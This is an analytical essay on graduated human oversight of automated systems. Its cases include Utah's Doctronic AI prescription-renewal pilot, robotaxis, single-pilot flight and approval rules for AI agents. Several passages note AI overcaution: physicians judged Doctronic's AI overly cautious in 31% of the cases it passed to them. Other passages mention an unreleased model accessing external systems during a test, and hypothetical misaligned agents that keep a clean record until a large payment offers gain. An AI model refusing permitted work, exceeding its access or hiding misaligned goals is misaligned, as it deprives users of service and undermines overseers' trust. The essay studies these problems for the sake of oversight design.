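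The physicians also judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, or about 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state office as welcoming overcaution in a new system. A tuned system would probably approve some cases that the present one rightly passes to physicians, and the 250 clean cases would be evidence only about the present, more cautious system. Mello similarly warned that a vendor may make large changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

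### Which drugs the AI may renew

Physician review in Utah shrinks as evidence accumulates, so it is uncertainty-based oversight. But the agreement also limits which drugs the AI may renew, and it excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, in all three phases, no matter how often the AI's decisions match those of physicians.

The agreement's stated reason for excluding controlled drugs is that the drugs it covers must have a low potential for abuse. Some people who want opioids will lie to get them, so a good record with honest patients buying blood pressure tablets would be weak evidence of how the AI would handle such requests. Outside testers who tried to trick Doctronic's system found vulnerabilities, although the office thinks its safeguards would stop it from dispensing controlled drugs. Utah also can't waive the federal law on controlled substances. The exclusion is therefore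 based on the possible harm, doubt about how the AI handles deception, and the limits of the state's power.

Some permitted drugs would keep human checks however well the AI performed, so in practice these checks are based on the stakes. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban see a physician after about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of permitted drugs.

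Injectable drugs are harder to classify. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company left them out for safety reasons. He hopes to add some, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe and effective. By his account, the exclusion is uncertainty-based, because a good record would end it.

However, injectable drugs differ in how much harm they can do. Too much insulin can kill someone within hours, while the usual side effect of a GLP-1 drug is nausea. Glipizide and glimepiride, which are tablets, can also cause dangerously low blood sugar, and both were on the list from the start.

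Suppose a physician's review costs $10 and catches 60% of wrong renewals. If a wrong GLP-1 renewal does $2,000 of harm on average, review is worth its cost when more than about 0.83% of renewals are wrong, and the company would need 600 renewals in which the physicians found no errors to end the reviews. If a wrong insulin renewal does $200,000 of harm, the company would need 60,000 such renewals, all for insulin, because a record with tablets is weak evidence about injected doses. The exclusion of GLP-1 drugs could reasonably end after a modest trial. Ending the exclusion of insulin would take so much evidence that the exclusion would, in practice, be based on the size of the possible harm.

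The office seems to accept this reasoning. It states its general rule in the *Frequently Asked Questions*: "Nothing is excluded forever, but the evidence we require rises with the risk." Yet the schedule requires 250 prescriptions for every group of medicines, from vitamins to blood thinners. The extra physician visits partly make up for this, but the number of prescriptions should also rise with the risk.

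### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without these checks may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

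The board wanted Doctronic's trial suspended "pending further discussion", so its condition for restarting it was consultation rather than any particular result. It didn't claim that Doctronic's AI made more mistakes than physicians do. Part of its complaint was about authority. Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), summarised the state's attitude as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

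The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, so the trial already met the normal standard of care. It added that officials could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks.

This was a good reason to let phase one continue, but it doesn't answer the objection to later phases, because the schedule removes the safeguard officials were relying on. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made this point in May, objecting that human review in such schemes becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

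The office and the board have since formed a joint working group. In July, ABC News reported that physicians were still reviewing every order and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October, and any extension needed a new decision by the office.

Utah has meanwhile expanded its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports on further trials by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and on two large health systems that have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes new trials in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Neither development shows that Doctronic's system is ready to work without prior review, though the state's use of outside evaluators suggests that it took some of the criticism seriously.

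### Robotaxis without safety drivers

Robotaxi companies have gone much further in removing human checks. At first, a safety driver sat behind the wheel and took over when the car was about to make a mistake. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the cars to the public. A second agency decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

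Safety drivers prevented crashes and also provided evidence of how the cars would drive without them. In 2019 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers. When a driver took over, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise. Those miles, together with 65,000 driven with no one at the wheel, produced 18 actual collisions or contacts and 29 simulated ones. Waymo opened its driverless service there to the public in October 2020.

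That record could show a lot about minor crashes but very little about deaths. By the rule of three, 6.1 million miles without a death rule out only rates above one death in about 2 million miles, about 45 times the American average. Waymo and its regulators therefore removed the safety drivers long before anyone could have met the 275-million-mile standard that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The cars had driven 31 million of those miles in the previous three months, and at that pace they would pass 275 million around the end of 2026. But this evidence came from driving without safety drivers, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to remove them.

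Mileage requirements for permits can also be too low. In 2025 California proposed that companies complete at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. Driving that far without a crash rules out a rate of more than about one crash per 17,000 miles. An American driver covers roughly 17,000 miles in 15 months, so the requirement would exclude a car that crashes about once a year but not one that crashes every three years.

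California has also restored human oversight after reducing it. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let it continue testing with safety drivers. Reducing oversight in steps based on a company's own data also depends on the company reporting honestly. Regulators accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, and the company later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report.

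Outsiders can also find errors that don't show up in an average. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to show that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles, even though its overall crash record had remained excellent.

### Airliners with fewer pilots

Europe's aviation regulator considered removing a human check and decided against it for now. Long-haul airliners usually carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls while the others rest. Manufacturers wanted permission to leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise, which would let a crew of two take turns resting. A longer-term proposal was to have only one pilot on board.

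In 2025, research institutes commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show that flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise was as safe as flying with two. Among other problems, a lone pilot could fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, would have nobody to cross-check her actions, and would need toilet breaks. A colleague woken in an emergency might also take several minutes to think clearly.

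A rough calculation shows how much the second pilot contributes. Aviation doctors have often accepted a 1% chance per year that an airline pilot will be suddenly incapacitated, partly because another pilot can take over. That rate is about one incapacitation per 900,000 hours. To meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the aircraft or the resting pilot would have to handle all but about one in 1,100 of these emergencies.

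Demonstrating this on passenger flights would take 3 billion hours without a crash from this cause. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day with one pilot at the controls, would need about 800 years to fly that many hours. Researchers can simulate a pilot's collapse as often as they like, but they also have to show that the simulation is realistic.

The agency based its decision on uncertainty, although the stakes explain why it demanded so much evidence. It shelved rules for smaller crews without ruling them out permanently, and turned to research on cockpits that could detect when a pilot is incapacitated and help with her work. It also set a clearer standard than Utah did, requiring the new arrangement to be at least as safe as the old one. Utah can't apply the same test to Doctronic because it hasn't measured how often ordinary physicians approve a renewal they shouldn't.

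### What the schedules share and lack

Utah's newer trials have a stricter schedule than Doctronic's. In the acne trial, an AI made by Nolla Health diagnoses mild cases and recommends creams. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two physicians must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after it reaches 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnant patient whom it should have referred.

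| Case | Stated threshold | Independent data | Checks after the human steps back | Way back to full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | 250 prescriptions per group, with no pass mark | Evaluation started after launch | 5–10% of renewals a month | The state can change or cancel the trial |
| Utah's newer treatment trials | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Outside auditors examine decision logs | At least 10% a month | Automatic after a severe event |
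| Robotaxis in California | Permits in stages, with no required crash rate | Public crash reports, though companies supply most of the data | Continued crash reporting | The state can suspend driverless permits |
| European airliners | As safe as two pilots at the controls | Research institutes working for the regulator | None needed yet | Two pilots remain |

All the schedules keep a human involved while evidence is gathered, and all leave the final decision to a regulator rather than the company. Their main weakness is in matching the evidence they require to the harm a mistake could cause. Even the 95% standard in Utah's newer trials permits disagreement about one prescription in 20, which is sensible for acne cream but would be alarming for insulin.

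Continued sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a software update causes ten harmful renewals in a month. A 10% random sample has a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has a 40% chance. Physicians would do better to check a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs and of those made soon after an update. The agreement with Doctronic requires neither, though it does require a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to physicians.

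Returning to full review also requires enough physicians to do it. If Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month in phase three, its physicians would check between 500 and 1,000 of them. A return to full review after a serious error would suddenly give them 10 to 20 times as many. They would have to either rush, and so catch a smaller share of the AI's errors just when it had proved unreliable, or leave patients waiting for their medicine. The company could avoid this by arranging for extra physicians in advance, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

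## Approval rules for AI agents as they become more capable

Doctronic's system passes a prescription renewal to a physician when something about the case is unclear, and it never renews opioids, however clear the case is. Software agents ask people for approval on similar grounds. A confidence trigger makes an agent ask when it is not sure enough that it is right, and a stakes trigger makes it ask before any action that would be damaging or hard to undo, no matter how sure it is.

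Users seem to want oversight for both reasons. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when their instructions were ambiguous.

### Four invoices and two triggers

The invoice agent can be sure or unsure about a payment, and the payment can be small or large. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors.

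| Invoice | Chance of error | Possible loss | Expected loss that one review prevents | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper, everything matches | 0.1% | $180 | $0.11 | Pay |
| Printer paper, smudged scan | 20% | $180 | $22 | Ask a clerk |
| Production line, everything matches | 0.01% | $10 million | $600 | Ask the head of finance |
| Production line, new bank details | 10% | $10 million | $600,000 | Hold the payment and phone the supplier |

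In the last case, approval alone is too weak a safeguard, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would still leave an expected loss of $400,000.

Suppose the agent asked for approval only when it was less than 99% sure. It would pay a $10 million invoice without asking if it was 99.5% sure, at an expected loss of $50,000. It would also ask about printer paper when it was 98% sure, spending $5 to prevent an expected loss of about $2. The company could protect the largest payments by raising the cutoff to 99.99992%, but then a clerk would have to approve almost everything. Fraud makes this worse because a good forger produces invoices that the agent is sure about.

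An approval rule based only on stakes fails in a different way, by missing small errors that add up. Suppose the agent asks for approval only on payments above $1 million, and 1,000 of the year's 50,000 invoices are for small amounts but hard to read. If the agent gets a fifth of those wrong and each error costs $1,000, the company loses $200,000 a year. Having people review those 1,000 invoices would cost $5,000 and prevent $120,000 of the loss.

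The company can enforce the stakes trigger outside the agent, by having its payment software refuse any transfer above $1 million without a signature. The confidence trigger usually depends on the agent estimating its own accuracy, which language models do poorly. But stakes are easier to recognise in payments than in most other work. A coding agent may delete a folder it has mistaken for a temporary copy. A rule for software agents therefore has to name kinds of action, such as deleting or publishing, instead of relying on the agent to recognise which actions are high-stakes.

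### Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, and the last is human oversight.

The contributors accept that people can't approve every action when an agent carries out long chains of them. They want people to make decisions at defined points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". They also want agents to earn autonomy, so that approval requirements can be relaxed for those that prove reliable.

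Relaxing approval rules for agents with good records seems to conflict with basing approval on whether an action is reversible. A good record may lower the risk of an action by showing that the agent is less likely to make an error, but it can't make the action reversible.

A company should sometimes let an AI agent take irreversible actions without approval, because an action can be irreversible without being very harmful. Suppose the agent emails price quotations to customers, which can't be unsent, and honouring a wrong one costs $500. If a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, it is worthwhile only when more than 1.7% of quotations are wrong. By the rule of three, 180 correct quotations in a row would give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below that threshold, which would be enough to end the reviews. A $10 million transfer to a stranger's account is also irreversible,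 but the company would need 3.6 million correct payments in a row before ending the same kind of review.

Principle 10 is consistent if the nature of the action determines how much evidence is needed, and the agent's record on that kind of action determines whether there is enough. An agent could then count as reliable for quotations but not for large payments. The requirement for human approval could in principle end even for the most harmful irreversible actions, but in practice hardly any record would be long enough.

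Someone could instead read the principle as permanently requiring approval for every irreversible action. That reading is also consistent, but a person would then have to approve each email, which is the kind of burden the contributors wanted to avoid. It would be wrong to read the principle as saying that a good overall record justifies relaxing approval for everything.

The way the principle divides responsibility makes that mistake easier to make. Developers are supposed to use performance data to decide when approval can be relaxed, while the organisations that deploy agents are supposed to match human intervention to each action. A developer may know how its agent performs for thousands of customers without knowing that a $10 million error would bankrupt one of them. Developers should therefore supply the evidence about errors but leave the decision to someone who knows how much harm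 an error could do.

The companion report also leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. Such an agent might handle small payments perfectly until it could gain something from a large one, so its good record would be misleading.

### Other frameworks and a legal limit

Other proposals have the same problem. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from agents that only make recommendations to agents that act alone while people set policy. Human involvement falls as measured reliability improves. The paper cites KnowNo, an earlier system in which a robot asks for help when its confidence is too low. KnowNo has a statistical guarantee about how often the robot succeeds, but a success rate counts all failures equally, whether the robot drops a spoon or a knife.

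*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) says that "high-risk or low-confidence actions" may need a person's authorisation, so either condition can be enough on its own. The paper also allows oversight requirements to fall as performance improves, but it doesn't separate the requirements that depend on performance from those that depend on harm.

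If approval is required when an agent's confidence falls below a cutoff, people rarely have to loosen the rule as the agent improves. As long as the agent estimates its own accuracy well, fewer cases fall below the cutoff and it asks for approval less often. If approval is required when the stakes are above a limit, someone has to decide to loosen the rule, because a $10 million invoice stays above the limit however good the agent becomes.

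Some limits don't depend on performance. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), 18 senior practitioners described how their organisations decide whether to trust AI. One of them, an architect working on defence surveillance, said that national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology could do. But he expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict. The limit would then end because waiting for a person had become a greater disadvantage, even if the system were no more accurate than before.

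An engineering consultant in the same study, who works on underwater vehicles, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. He had a human in the loop mainly because of uncertainty, while the architect had one because of a legal duty. Both might describe their policy as "human in the loop", but only the consultant's would end after enough successful missions.

### How people use approval settings

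Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one prompt and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

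Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is a reasonable way to supervise software work, since people can test code and usually undo changes. But while an interruption can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, it may come too late to stop a bank transfer. In a separate sample of nearly one million actions, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible.

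People might relax approval because they have good evidence that agents perform well, or because they are tired or in the habit of saying yes. If evidence were the main reason, they should give agents more freedom in tasks that agents do well and become stricter when they learn of failures. The survey by Wu and colleagues found little sign of either. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

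Higher stakes didn't seem to make people stricter either. For six of seven types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. People who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly more careful about its actions, with 61% often approving some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. The volunteers reported their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

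Anthropic's figures could reflect habit, but they could also reflect users gradually gaining reasons to trust the agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, without the jumps one would expect if users were mainly responding to new models. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also occur because people who distrust an agent are less likely to use it 750 times, which leaves more trusting users in the data.

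Fatigue is also a plausible explanation. In the survey, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, even though most said that agents reduced their workload. But neither study measured whether people became less careful during a long session, or what share of bad actions they caught. The figures therefore show that people loosen approval as they gain experience, but not that they are right to do so.

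An agent may not ask about every problem that a person needs to catch. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. But in the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) covers, users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than Claude Code asked (about 3%). Users also corrected or objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts. Some had presumably changed their minds, but a person relying on the agent to raise every problem would have missed many of them.

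Some designers want agents to learn when to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that learns this from the user's past approvals, rejections and corrections. This could spare people many pointless questions. But if a tired user approves 97 out of 100 requests without reading them, the agent may stop asking because it treats those approvals as evidence that it is reliable.

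When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, over half of the answers mentioned limits on what an agent can do, ways to see what it is doing, or ways to undo its actions. These measures mostly reduce the harm from an error, so they can justify looser approval rules even if the agent makes as many errors as before.

### More actions and wider access

A more capable agent usually makes fewer errors on a given task, but people usually give it different tasks as it improves. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides coding tools into six levels. At the lowest level, the tool suggests a line of code and the developer accepts or rejects it. At the fourth, the agent runs commands, so a mistake can damage the developer's computer or a connected service. At the fifth, the developer approves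 only the finished work, and errors can reach shared systems before anyone checks them.

A system's total expected loss without review is the number of actions it takes multiplied by *p* and *L*. Suppose the invoice company replaces its agent with one that makes a tenth as many errors per action. Because the new agent is more reliable, the company also lets it order supplies, answer suppliers' emails and correct the accounts, so it takes 100 times as many actions.

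| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per year | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Error probability | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Errors per year | 50 | 500 |
| Average loss per error | $500 | $500 |
| Expected loss per year | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected loss that one review prevents | $0.30 | $0.03 |

The total expected loss has risen tenfold, even though each action is ten times safer. The company may still be much better off. If every action saves $2 of work, the annual saving has risen from $100,000 to $10 million.

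The larger total justifies safeguards that cover many actions at once, but it doesn't justify having a clerk approve more actions, since each $5 review now prevents only three cents of loss. Suppose monitoring software costs $50,000 a year and would halve the losses. It would have saved only $12,500 with the old agent, so it wasn't worth buying, but it would save $125,000 with the new one.

A single fault may also cause many errors at once. If a faulty update made 1% of actions wrong, the old agent would make one or two errors on the first day and the new agent would make 137. A weekly check that was adequate for the old agent might find the fault only after the new agent had made nearly 1,000 errors. The new agent needs less checking of each action, but its overseers need to detect faults sooner and be able to stop the agent faster.

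Larger tasks have a similar effect. A ten-step task has about a 1% chance of containing an error if each step goes wrong once in 1,000 times. A 1,000-step task has nearly a 10% chance, even if each step goes wrong only once in 10,000 times. A person who approves only the finished result of the longer task is more likely to be reviewing flawed work and has 100 times as many steps to check.

Greater capability can also increase the harm from a single error or misuse. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could discover new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into attacks without a person directing each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards because the model was more capable. In July, OpenAI had reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model that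 keeps working on a hard problem for a long time has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

### A model oversight rule

The invoice company could write a rule that keeps the two reasons for approval separate:

1. A clerk approves every payment of up to $1 million because nobody knows how often this version of the agent is wrong.
2. Where an error could lose up to $1,000, the clerk's approval ends once an independent auditor has checked 760 randomly chosen invoices and found no more than two errors. For larger possible losses, the number of invoices rises in proportion.
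3. The head of finance approves every payment above $1 million because one error could bankrupt the company. A good record doesn't end this requirement. She reconsiders it each January, or sooner if the possible loss changes.
4. If the vendor updates the model or the company gives the agent new powers, the clerk resumes approving payments until the agent passes a new audit.
5. The clerk also resumes if a monthly sample of 400 payments contains three errors, if the agent accepts forged bank details, or if the number or value of its payments doubles.

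An audit can rule out error rates above 0.83%, the review threshold for a $1,000 loss, by finding no errors in 360 invoices or at most two in 760. An agent that errs on one invoice in 1,000 should pass, but it would fail the 360-invoice audit 30% of the time and the 760-invoice audit 4% of the time.

New evidence about small payments is cheap to collect, and the company receives 760 invoices in less than a week. If the vendor updates the model every two months, the clerk will have to check about 4,600 invoices a year, which will cost $23,000. The company could also try each new version on old invoices before using it, though these won't contain new kinds of fraud.

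The rule covers new powers because an unchanged system can fail when people give it more to do. The underwater-vehicle consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who extended a $5 million vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a later test, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown.

The monthly sample is a compromise. If the agent keeps making one error per 1,000 payments, a monthly sample will contain three or more errors by chance about once in ten years. If the error rate rises to 1%, the first month's sample has about a three in four chance of revealing the change. Forged bank details need a separate trigger because one case can matter more than many misread amounts.

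The company must also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its official setting allows. Like Mitchell and colleagues, it recommends planting errors and watching how reviewers work. If the head of finance missed most planted forgeries, the third clause would need a better safeguard, such as a phone call to the supplier. If the owners also want her to be personally accountable for large payments, the rule should list that as a separate reason.

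### OpenAI's staged safeguards

OpenAI's recent changes resemble parts of this rule. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during staff use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment for public release.

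These stages limit how many actions a model can take, and how much it can affect, before the company has learned more about it. For example, during limited staff use of a long-running model, OpenAI noticed failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

OpenAI also tightens controls after incidents. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

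The two companies differ mainly in how they decide when a requirement ends. The invoice company counts errors, while OpenAI is moving towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration that will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

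An argument is probably the best available basis for such decisions, because reviewers can't observe 3,000 attempts at an AI takeover and confirm that all were harmless. But it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement than an audit with a pass mark does. OpenAI could leave less to judgement by stating which safeguards depend on the probability of harm and which on its severity. It already estimates both for several risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

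### Gamed evidence

One objection to an exit condition is that it gives people a reason to manipulate the evidence. The vendor wants to sell its agent, and a manager may have promised to cut the cost of clerks. They could choose easy invoices for the audit or repeat it until the agent passes. An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong should fail, and it has about a 2% chance of passing the 760-invoice audit on a single try. If the vendor can try ten times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 17%.

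To make the audit harder to rig, the company should set the pass mark before testing, let the auditor choose the invoices, and count every attempt. The auditor should also report to the owners, not to the manager whose budget depends on the result. The third clause limits the damage too, because someone who rigged the audit of small payments would still need the head of finance's approval for a $10 million payment.

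OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Independence does little good without access, because an honest auditor who saw only the invoices the vendor had selected could still pass a bad agent.

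These precautions reduce the problem but do not remove it, particularly for safety cases, where a developer can present weak evidence persuasively. If no independent reviewer can check the evidence, the company should keep the approval requirement.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

An approval rule that no test result can end may long outlast the need for it. If the head of finance keeps approving four $10 million invoices a year unnecessarily, and each approval costs $200, the company wastes $800 a year. Having a clerk unnecessarily approve all 50,000 invoices, at $5 each, would waste $250,000 a year. Companies should therefore keep such rules narrow, so that being slow to remove them wastes little money.

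A review date helps, but someone has to decide in advance what happens if everyone forgets it. The $1 million requirement should continue by default, because an unnecessary approval does little harm and a missing one could bankrupt the company. The clerk should also keep approving small payments until the agent passes its audit, but the audit should have a deadline. Otherwise a manager who likes having a large department could avoid ever testing the agent.

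People can also drop an approval rule while the reason for it still holds, as the defence architect expected would happen in a war. Whoever ends a requirement based on the size of the possible harm should have to record what has changed, such as the possible harm itself, the other safeguards or the consequences of waiting. During a war, a government might decide that its forces can no longer wait for human approval, and it might be right. But if the war is the only thing that has changed, the government should not be able to claim that its weapons have become reliable.
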